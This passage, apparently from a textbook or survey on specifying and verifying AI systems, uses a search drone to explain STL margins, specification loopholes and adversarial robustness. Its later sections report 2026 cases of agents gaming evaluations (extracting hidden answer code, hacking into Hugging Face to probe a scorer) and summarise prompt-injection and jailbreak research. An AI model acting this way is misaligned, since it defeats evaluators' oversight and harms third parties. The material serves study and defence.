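This works for every STL formula. If each number in a list changes by less than r, the smallest and largest numbers also change by less than r. The margin is computed entirely from minimums, maximums and changes of sign, so it also changes by less than r, and a margin of size r cannot cross zero. The same argument applies to failures, so if a flight has a margin of −2, no disturbance smaller than 2 m can turn it into a pass.

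A disturbance larger than the margin does not always change the verdict. For example, a gust that pushes the drone 3 m further from every wall does no harm. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proved that the calculated margin never overstates how much disturbance a signal can tolerate, but it can understate it. The specification "the clearance is at least 5 m or at most 5 m" is true whatever the drone does, yet at a clearance of 6 m its calculated margin is only 1 m. An engineer who relies on the margin will therefore sometimes be too cautious, which is safer near a wall than not being cautious enough.

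### What a margin leaves out

The literature usually calls this margin "robustness", which is confusing because the margin describes a single flight. A drone with a margin of 1.5 on a clear day could have a margin of −4 in fog. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) calls the number an "STL satisfaction value" and reserves "robustness" for how the system handles changes in its surroundings. Finding out how often the drone meets its specification over many flights requires testing.

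The margin also doesn't measure timing. A drone that sends its 3.2 m report after 20 seconds and one that sends it after 299 seconds both get a margin of 1.8 for that clause, although a two-second delay would make the second drone miss the deadline. Donzé and Maler proposed a separate time margin, which measures how far events can shift before the verdict changes. In this example, the first drone's report could be delayed by 280 seconds and the second's by only 1 second.

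Flight logs record readings only at intervals, and between readings the drone may have flown closer to a wall than the log shows. Fainekos and Pappas worked out conditions under which the readings are enough to judge the whole flight. Suppose the log has a reading every tenth of a second and the clearance cannot change faster than 10 m per second. Every moment is then within a twentieth of a second of a reading, so the true clearance is never more than 0.5 m below the nearest reading. If the lowest reading is 6.5 m, the drone never came closer than 6 m, and engineers can still claim a margin of 1 for clearance.

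Designers also have to choose which kind of margin to use. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) introduced one based on averages over time, which makes it easier for a controller to compute a good course. But a plain average can hide a violation. If the third clearance had been 4 m instead of 6.5 m, the four margins would have been 7, 4, −1 and 3, which average 3.25 even though the drone broke the rule.

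The example compares metres with metres, but a specification might also limit the drone's speed, which has different units. Taking the smaller of 1.5 m and 0.8 m per second makes little sense. Rewriting the speed limit in kilometres per hour would turn 0.8 into 2.9 and change which clause sets the overall margin. Someone therefore has to decide how many metres of clearance are worth a given amount of speed.

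### Why perception is hard to specify

The calculation of e assumed that testers knew where the SUV was. They do on a test range, but on a mission the drone has only its images and other sensor readings, so the lack of a formula for a red SUV becomes a problem. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised the problem of how to specify a self-driving car module that distinguishes people from other objects.

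*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs only replaces one concept that nobody can specify with four more. *CAMUS* (2019) describes the difficulty as circular. To state formally that a car detected every pedestrian in an image, engineers need to know whether there are any and where they are. If they had a method that could find this out without mistakes, they would already have the detector they were trying to check.

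In practice, the labelled training images serve as an implicit specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* says engineers should check that these data are correct and complete, but concedes that such a specification is not mathematically precise. The labels give the right answer only for the images in the training set, so people can still disagree about the right answer for a new image.

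Researchers have found partial ways round this. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing AI-based systems, calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible" and specifies the behaviour of the whole system instead. If the network mistakes a lorry for a van but the drone keeps 5 m away from it, the mistake doesn't matter for safety. This approach works well for avoiding collisions but helps less with finding the red SUV, because that mission depends on identifying vehicles correctly.

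*CAMUS* proposes including the simulator in the specification. A programmer who places an SUV in a simulated street knows exactly where it is, so engineers can state what the network should report. But this specification covers the SUV only as the simulator draws it. If the simulator draws shadows badly, a network could satisfy the specification and still fail in a real street.

A third approach requires the network's answers to be consistent. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) develops a logic for such requirements and cites the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing its classification of her and so could not predict her path. A rule for the drone might forbid a vehicle's label from changing between neighbouring video frames.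 Engineers can check this without knowing the right label, but a network that labels the SUV a van in every frame will pass.

Even when every quantity is measurable, people can write the wrong formula. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) calls translating an English requirement into temporal logic "not always straightforward". "Report the SUV within 300 seconds" could mean 300 seconds from take-off or from the first sighting. It also doesn't specify whether every report has to be right or only one.

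A correct formula can also go out of date when the mission changes. The 5 m clearance may suit a search over open streets but keep the drone out of a narrow alley where the next target is parked.

### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

The drone's specification has a loophole, because "eventually" requires only one good report. Suppose the search area is a square kilometre. A drone could hover over its launch point, divide the area into squares 7 m wide and report a red SUV at the centre of each one. Any SUV parked in the area would be less than 5 m from one of these centres. The drone would have to send 20,449 reports, or about 68 per second, but it would pass without switching on its camera. A finer grid would increase its margin.

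No engineer would build this drone on purpose, but a training procedure that rewarded the margin and did not penalise reports might produce something like it.

Roth and colleagues use the term "specification overfitting" for a related failure, in which developers improve a system's score on a specified measure, such as robustness or fairness, while its performance on the main task or on other measures gets worse. An extreme example they give is a classifier that always outputs the same answer, which is useless but perfectly robust to adversarial attacks because no change to the input can alter its output.

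One survey covered 74 heavily cited papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured some property beyond ordinary task performance. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve that property. Yet 26 of the 74 included no analysis that could reveal specification overfitting, and only two combined several specification measures with a detailed look at task performance. Most of the papers did not explain how developers should use the measure. The survey counts what researchers reported and does not show how often overfitting happened, but it suggests that many researchers would have missed it.

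Companies may have a stronger incentive to optimise a measure as the law comes to depend on it. Roth and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act is based on the implicit assumptions that every requirement has an accurate metric and that changing a system to satisfy the metric will not harm its overall performance. Companies that follow the official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. A company could therefore have good legal reasons to improve its score even if the product got worse.

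Two cases from 2026 show how much depends on the scoring rule when the system is capable enough to exploit it. Both involve language-model agents working on software, which have far more ways to exploit a scoring rule than a drone does. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

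| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour was the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it was not a neutral compromise. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Its standard rule is still the most sensible of the three if the aim is to learn which tasks the model can do as intended, though a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it without cheating.

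The other case, in July, did real damage. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the test's automated scorer worked, more than by stealing answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks because of an oversight by the test's designers, so they could pass only by cheating. METR based its judgement largely on the agents' messages and written reasoning, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools it called "often-unreliable". But the finding fits the rest of its account, in which the agents spent days looking for general ways to fool the scorer.

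The test was meant to find out whether the agents could exploit certain software flaws. The scorer was only a way of measuring that, but the agents put their effort into it.

### When a system meets a bad specification

The filming drone met all three of DARPA's conditions because its specification left out privacy. The drone that guesses is a stronger objection to the definition, because its specification does not require it to look for the SUV, yet it would do better on all three conditions than a drone that searches with a camera and reports what it finds. It is robust to fog, heavy traffic and patterns painted on car roofs because it never looks at anything. Its assurance case needs little more than a short geometric argument and evidence that it can hover safely. It is also highly predictable, since it sends the same reports on every flight.

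The fitness models in DARPA's definition do not rule this drone out either. At most four of its 20,449 reports are correct, an accuracy of about 0.02 per cent, but the definition requires a system to be predictable with respect to fitness. Taken literally, a system can meet that requirement with a low score, and this drone's score is easy to predict. DARPA clearly wanted good performance too, and set separate targets for it. Still, the objection succeeds against the definition as written, under which a system is only as trustworthy as its specification is good. The definition's defenders have to show that people can find and fix bad specifications.

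The people writing a specification could start by asking its users. A soldier who reads it might notice that it permits guessing. Advocates of formal specifications often claim that people can understand them, but Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made such claims, none of which had tested them on anyone but their authors. They then showed 62 people STL specifications for a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether a robot team that obeyed each one would always win.

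The participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half the specifications in the test were valid, so someone who approved every one would have scored about 50 per cent. When a specification allowed the robots to lose, participants were more often wrong than right, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no detectable difference.

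This is a problem for any plan that asks soldiers to approve a specification by reading a formula. Participants tended to err by approving specifications that permit failure, which is the dangerous kind of mistake. But they were judging written rules, and soldiers would probably find it easier to judge behaviour. Engineers could search for the strangest flights that satisfy the specification and play them back. Soldiers would not need training in logic to object to a drone that reports 20,000 SUVs. Siu and colleagues did not test this approach, and it works only if the search finds the strange flight.

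Using several fitness models is a more promising reply. Measuring accuracy would expose the guessing drone immediately, if someone sets a minimum score. Roth and colleagues likewise favour reporting several measures together and examining task performance closely, since a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. They also note that the creators of some test sets ask developers not to train on them. Keeping some measures out of training is good practice because the system has had less opportunity to adapt to them.

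The Hugging Face incident shows the limits of adding checks. According to METR, the agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. They did not simply submit these answers, because they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, but the agents still looked for ways to defeat it. More measures make a specification harder to exploit, but a capable enough system may try to get around each one.

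Specifications can also change when someone finds a fault in them. To close the loophole, engineers could require every report to be accurate to within 5 m:

φ′ = φ ∧ G[0,300](the drone sends a report → e ≤ 5).

The guessing drone fails this, but so does an honest drone that makes one mistake among twenty good reports, which may be stricter than the soldiers want. They might prefer to keep φ and set a minimum accuracy of 90 per cent. Either way, the engineers have to check the drone again, because evidence that it met the old specification may not show that it meets the new one.

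Revising the specification can also make matters worse. DARPA asked researchers for methods that could change the specification to enlarge the "assured region", the part of the drone's behaviour space in which it has been shown to meet its specification. Sometimes the specification should change, for example if a 5 m limit rules out half the streets in a town and 3 m is safe. But relaxing the limit to 3 m also raises the clearance margin in the worked example from 1.5 to 3.5, and the overall margin from 1.5 to 1.8, without any change in how the drone flew. The team that builds the drone benefits from a looser limit, so the decision should be made by someone who would be held responsible for a collision.

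## Robustness to adversarial perturbations

An opponent who wants the drone to break its specification will probably start with the camera network, because most of the mission depends on its labels. Researchers have studied such attacks mainly on image classifiers, networks that give a whole picture one label. They usually test for local robustness, which extends the earlier constraint on the camera network f to any measure of distance. At an image x, it requires that

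f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the original image and the altered one, and ε is the largest distance the opponent may use. The property is local because it concerns one image and those near it. A network can satisfy the property while giving all these images the same wrong label, so researchers tend to report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly, both unaltered and under every allowed change.

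### Choosing the distance, the limit and the opponent

A digital image is a list of brightness values, three for each pixel. Researchers usually scale these values to between 0 and 1. A norm combines the changes to the values into a single distance.

| Norm | What it measures | What a small limit permits |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one value | A faint change to every pixel |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | A faint change everywhere, or a stronger one in a few places |
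| ℓ0 | The number of values that change | Any change at all to a few pixels |

Much of the work on small images uses an ℓ∞ perturbation bound of ε = 8/255. Cameras commonly record brightness in 256 levels, so each value may change by at most eight levels, which people can barely see.

A pattern painted on an SUV's roof breaks that limit. If the roof fills 200 pixels, the paint changes only those pixels, but it can change them by nearly the full range, about 30 times what the limit allows. A network could be perfectly robust under this definition and still misclassify the painted SUV. Raising the exposure by ten steps also breaks the limit, even though the picture still clearly shows the same SUV.

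The value of ε matters just as much. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.5, an opponent could turn any picture into the same flat grey, so no network could tell SUVs from vans. Accuracy collapses at much smaller values of ε. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) includes results for a small type of network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. With training against attacks, the network kept 47 per cent accuracy at ε = 8/255, 22 per cent at 16/255 and 11 per cent at 32/255, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

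Testers also have to decide what the opponent knows. In a white-box attack the opponent has the network's weights, while in a black-box attack they can only submit images and see the outputs. White-box is the safer assumption for a military drone, because an enemy may shoot one down and copy its software. The opponent's access to the image matters too. Li, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*, point out that someone can easily wear patterned glasses to evade a face-recognition system but would struggle to edit the image in the system's memory. The standard definition lets the opponent edit every pixel separately, which a person with a paintbrush can't do, but it limits the size of the changes, and paint can exceed that limit.

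### Attacks and certificates

Each image has some distance r at which the label first changes, but r can't be found just by inspecting the network. A successful attack at distance 0.3 gives an upper bound, because it proves that r is at most 0.3. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation in a stated set changes the result, and it gives a lower bound by proving that r is greater than the certified ε. A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, since a better attack might have succeeded.

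Over a whole test set, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified.

Most attacks in testing use the gradient, which measures how fast the network's output changes with each input value. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but a tester using projected gradient descent (PGD) holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The tester takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the correct label's score, pulls back any value that has moved too far, and repeats.

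A network with two inputs is enough to show the idea:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = 2·h1 − h2

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose the specification requires y to be above 0. At the input (0.8, 0.2), h1 is 0.6 and h2 is 0, so y is 1.2 and the network passes. Lowering x1 and raising x2 both reduce y. With ε = 0.3 under ℓ∞, the search can reach (0.5, 0.5), where y is 0 and the network fails, so r is at most 0.3.

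Gradient searches can miss failures. For example, a network that rounds its output has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the search has no direction to follow even if a failure is nearby. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, not all of which need gradients. The leaderboard's table from late 2020 lists four published methods for making networks robust that kept between 89 and 94 per cent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, none of them exceeded 1.4 per cent accuracy.

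Even for networks with real robustness, a stronger attack lowers the estimate. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares PGD with the stronger AutoAttack on robust networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 11 networks with 23 to 104 million weights, measured accuracy was 2.3 to 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The ranking also changed. A network with 69 million weights was more accurate than one with 26 million under PGD (48.4 against 46.0 per cent) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4 against 43.1 per cent). A buyer who relied on PGD would have picked the wrong one of the two, though the margin under AutoAttack was only 0.7 percentage points on a sample of 1,000 images.

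### Interval bounds

The simplest certificates come from interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value that each quantity could take. For the small network at ε = 0.1, x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. Then:

- x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and so does h1;
- x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.2;
- y is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6.

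Since 0.6 is above 0, the network meets the requirement for every input in the square. The proof covers infinitely many inputs with a few additions and needs no search.

At ε = 0.2 the method fails to prove the requirement that y be above 0. Since h1 can be as low as 0.2 and h2 as high as 0.4, the lower bound on y is 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. The true minimum of y in the square is 0.4, at the input (0.6, 0.4). The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h1, which needs x1 = 0.6, with the highest h2, which needs x1 = 1.0, and no input has both.

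The slack in interval bounds builds up from layer to layer in a deep network, and the bounds can become too loose to prove robustness even when the network is robust. Engineers can train a network so that its interval bounds stay tight, but doing so restricts which functions it can learn.

### Tighter bounds and branching

One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of single numbers. At ε = 0.2, let z = x1 + x2 − 1, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.2. Replacing h2 with this line gives

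y ≥ 2(x1 − x2) − 0.5(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.2 = 1.5x1 − 2.5x2 + 0.3.

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. The bound has risen from 0 to 0.2, which is enough for a certificate. It rose because the formula accounts for both parts of y using the same x1.

Branching removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem on the sign of z:

- If z ≤ 0, then h2 is 0, and y is at least 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.
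- If z ≥ 0, then h2 equals z exactly, so y = 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = x1 − 3x2 + 1. This is smallest at (0.6, 0.4), where it equals 0.4.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so y is at least 0.4 throughout the square, and this bound is the true minimum. The same split gives a minimum of 1.2 − 4ε for any ε up to 0.3. The requirement therefore holds for every ε below 0.3 and fails at 0.3, where the gradient search found a failure. For this input, the attack's upper bound on r equals the certificate's lower bound, so r is exactly 0.3.

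Branching is exact but can be very slow. Each ReLU whose input sign is uncertain may double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion. Practical tools combine linear bounds with branching and split only the cases that the bounds leave unresolved.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives an idea of how much branching adds. The competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which tries PGD, then linear bounds, then gives up. The organisers ran it on 186 problems involving 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 failures but only 54 of the 139 proofs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses similar bounds with branching and solved all 186 problems.

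### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks than branching does, because it uses only the network's outputs and doesn't require a detailed analysis of its internals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the method's standard guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every brightness value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the network on all the copies and returns the most common label.

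Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and suppose that p is above one half. Then no change with an ℓ2 distance below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the system's label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and when the opponent moves the image, the whole cloud moves with it. The opponent does best when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement, with the top label on the near side and another label on the far side. If a share p of the cloud starts on the near side, the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre. Moving the image by that distance, R, puts the centre on the boundary and leaves the top label with half the votes. With any other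 arrangement and the same p, the top label keeps at least half.

Engineers don't know the exact probability, p, so they estimate it by sampling. If 459 noisy copies all get the same label, they can be 99 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike one from interval bounds. Computing it in flight also takes a lot of computation, because a drone that checks ten frames a second would have to run its network 4,590 times a second.

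A radius of 1.16 is an ℓ2 distance, and it is small for a typical ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 brightness values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over all of them, a perturbation of that size changes each by 0.003, which is less than one step in 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 permits ℓ2 distances of up to about 6.1, far beyond the certified radius. Raising σ increases R for a given p, but heavier noise obscures the SUV and lowers p. Singh, Vatsa and Ratha summarised Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet as "slight robustness", which is fair for the size of the perturbations, although few other methods could certify anything on such large pictures at the time.

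### How robust the best image networks are

An ordinary network in RobustBench's 2020 table had 94.78 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 per cent under attack. The best robust network at the time reached 65.87 per cent under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 robust networks that the leaderboard listed by July 2026. These were the most robust in each category:

| Pictures | Limit | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
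|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Under the strictest CIFAR-10 perturbation limit, the record for accuracy under attack rose by less than ten percentage points after 2020. When attacked, the best network still mislabels about a quarter of the images, most of which it would otherwise label correctly. The newest leaderboard entry dates from 2024, so better networks may exist that nobody has submitted.

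Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Most of these networks learned through adversarial training, in which engineers alter pictures to fool the network and teach it the correct labels for them. Bunzel found that robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same design. The most robust network was 12.2 points less accurate than the most accurate ordinary network of any design, at 91 per cent.

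Whether that is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that an ordinary network with 91 per cent accuracy gets every attacked picture wrong, while the most robust network gets 78.8 per cent right without an attack and 62.12 per cent right with one. If q is the share of pictures that an opponent has altered, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall when

78.8(1 − q) + 62.12q > 91(1 − q),

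which means when q is above about 16 per cent. On these numbers, a drone that rarely meets a capable opponent would do better with the ordinary network. But a simple count treats all mistakes alike, and opponents choose their targets. A commander might accept many more random errors to prevent one that the enemy has planned.

### How much verifiers can prove

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The best source for lower bounds is the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP, which has been growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool can prove that the specification holds, produce an input that breaks it, or run out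 of time.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. The total flatters the field a little, because nearly a third of the problems concerned tiny text classifiers. Results varied a great deal by type of network:

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proofs | Failures found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
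| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all its problems, but some of them allowed the opponent to alter only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and ε was only 1/255. They were still hard because transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply varying quantities together, which makes tight bounds difficult to compute. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer problem sets also exclude many problems that basic methods could solve, so these figures understate what the tools can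 do on an average picture.

One set is closer to the drone's task of finding vehicles in a scene. It uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, and the property to prove is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object after any allowed change. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. However, the images are 52 by 52 pixels, and a much smaller network replaces most of the original detector. In another set, of indoor scenes, the perturbation is a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a drone moves between any two frames.

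Certified accuracy shows the gap between proof and testing most clearly. The competition included six networks trained to be easy to certify. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one of them had 57.19 per cent accuracy without attack and 35.49 per cent certified accuracy. The verifier ran out of time on another 1.34 per cent of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49 and 36.83 per cent. RobustBench's best network scored more than twice as high under attack at the same ε, at 75.28 per cent, but nobody has proved that a stronger attack would not lower that score.

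Smaller perturbation limits give higher certified accuracy but leave more pictures unresolved. At ε = 2/255, a wider network had 60.28 per cent certified accuracy, with a further 14.33 per cent of pictures unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent.

Certificates also depend on the software that produces them. Some tools in the competition gave wrong answers, which lose 150 points each, while correct answers earn 10. The organisers also count missing or invalid failure examples as wrong, so not every wrong answer was a false proof. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than α,β-CROWN. It finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The proposers of the transformer problems had removed almost all those with a known failure, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.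 ACT's transformer results might be correct, but they need independent checking. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

Rounding is another weak point. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but the drone's computer rounds at every step. If y is just above 0 in the proof, it could be 0 or below in flight. Engineers can guard against this by asking for a proof that y exceeds some small positive number.

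### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

After years of slow progress, some researchers asked whether robustness was possible at all. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to prove that for certain kinds of data, every classifier is vulnerable however it is trained.

In the simplest case, each image is a point on a sphere of radius 1 with one dimension for every brightness value. When a sphere has thousands of dimensions, nearly all of its surface is close to the equator, unlike the surface of an ordinary globe. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and on a sphere with that many dimensions, fewer than 3 points in 10 million lie in the northern hemisphere more than 0.1 from the equator.

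Suppose a classifier labels at most half of the sphere "SUV", so other labels cover at least half. Of all the regions that cover half a sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points close to it. So whatever shape the region with other labels has, fewer than 3 points in 10 million on the sphere are more than 0.1 away from it. Almost every point labelled "SUV" is therefore within 0.1 of a point with a different label.

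Real pictures of SUVs are not spread evenly over the sphere. Let V be the highest density of SUV pictures anywhere on it, relative to an even spread. The share of SUV pictures that are both correctly labelled and more than 0.1 from another label is then at most

3V / 10,000,000.

If V is 100,000, at most 3 per cent of SUV pictures can be safe. Any classifier with two or more labels assigns at least one of them to no more than half the sphere, so the limit always applies to at least one class. Shafahi and colleagues proved similar results for the cube, which better fits pixel values between 0 and 1.

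The formula's weakness is its dependence on V. If V is 10 million, the formula allows up to 300 per cent of SUV pictures to be safe, so it sets no limit. V could be vastly larger than that, because photographs occupy a minute part of the space of possible images, nearly all of which look like static. Shafahi and colleagues recognised this dependence. They also showed that adding dimensions does not necessarily make a classifier more vulnerable. Enlarging a picture multiplies its pixels, but the new pixels largely copy their neighbours, and a classifier can average them.

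The proof also applies to any rule that divides images into classes, whether that rule is a neural network or a careful person's judgement. Yet people do not seem to mistake SUVs for vans after invisible changes to a photograph. Either people have weaknesses that nobody has found, or photographs do not fit the theorem's assumptions closely enough for its result to matter.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that pictures of different classes in standard datasets are more than twice the usual ε apart. Two such pictures cannot both be within ε of the same altered image, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these pictures exists in principle. The poor results on CIFAR-10 therefore do not arise simply because its classes are too close together. However, the finding does not provide a way to train such a classifier, and future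 pictures might lie closer together.

Even where the theorem guarantees that a misclassified image exists within a short distance, it doesn't guarantee that an attacker could produce that image with paint. The case for inevitability is therefore unproven for photographs. It is a stronger argument against requiring robustness at every input and every distance, which DARPA's definition does not do if the set of perturbations is stated.

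### Adversarial text

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but cannot change a word by a similarly small amount, and the number of changed letters is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Changing one letter turns "do not enter the market" into "do now enter the market", which a system that takes orders should treat differently. "Keep out of the market" shares few letters with the original order but means the same. If robustness meant responding the same way whenever only a few letters change, the system would have to treat the first two orders alike but could treat the third differently.

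A language model represents words and sentences as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar when the meanings are similar. Researchers can apply ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits to changes in embeddings, but most points near a sentence's embedding do not correspond to any sentence. A failure at such a point may be impossible for an attacker to cause by typing.

The 2026 verification competition used safeNLP, whose networks decide either whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human or whether a message is a medical query. The designers took each relevant sentence and generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They then computed the variants' embeddings and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing them all. The specification requires the network to give every point in the box the same label. This improves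 on choosing one ε for all directions because the variants determine the shape of the box.

The two best tools solved all 1,080 problems, proving robustness in 418 and finding a failing point in the other 662. A failing point in a box may not represent any real sentence, so the 61 per cent failure rate does not measure how often rewording fools the networks. The proofs cover only rewordings whose embeddings fall inside the box, and an unusual phrasing could land outside it. They also apply to a small classifier with about 4,000 weights, while the much larger model that computes the embeddings remains unverified.

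Recent work on large language models has mostly replaced distance with a description of the opponent, which specifies what text they control, what they know about the system, how many attempts they get, and which outcome counts as a success. In prompt injection, for example, an opponent hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. There is no original text to measure distance from, and the hidden instructions can be any length.

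How well a defence works depends heavily on how many attempts an opponent can make. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an opponent with 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks may therefore be strong against a casual user but weak against someone who keeps trying.

As with images, many defences have done well only against weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. These results are again upper bounds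 on robustness, and the text literature contains almost no lower bounds for a model of that size.

A different approach limits what hostile text can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside material. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data may go. A web page can still supply false information, but it cannot add a step to the plan. This guarantee does not depend on how the language model responds to particular wording, so nobody has to define which texts are close to each other. The design is less flexible, because some tasks require a system to read a document before it can plan its next step.

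## Robustness to perturbations drawn from the domain

Much of what can go wrong for the drone, such as fog or fading light, does not involve an opponent. Limits on pixel changes describe these conditions poorly, as they do a change in exposure, so testers build this set of perturbations from what they know about where the system will operate.

### From a description of the town to a set of tests

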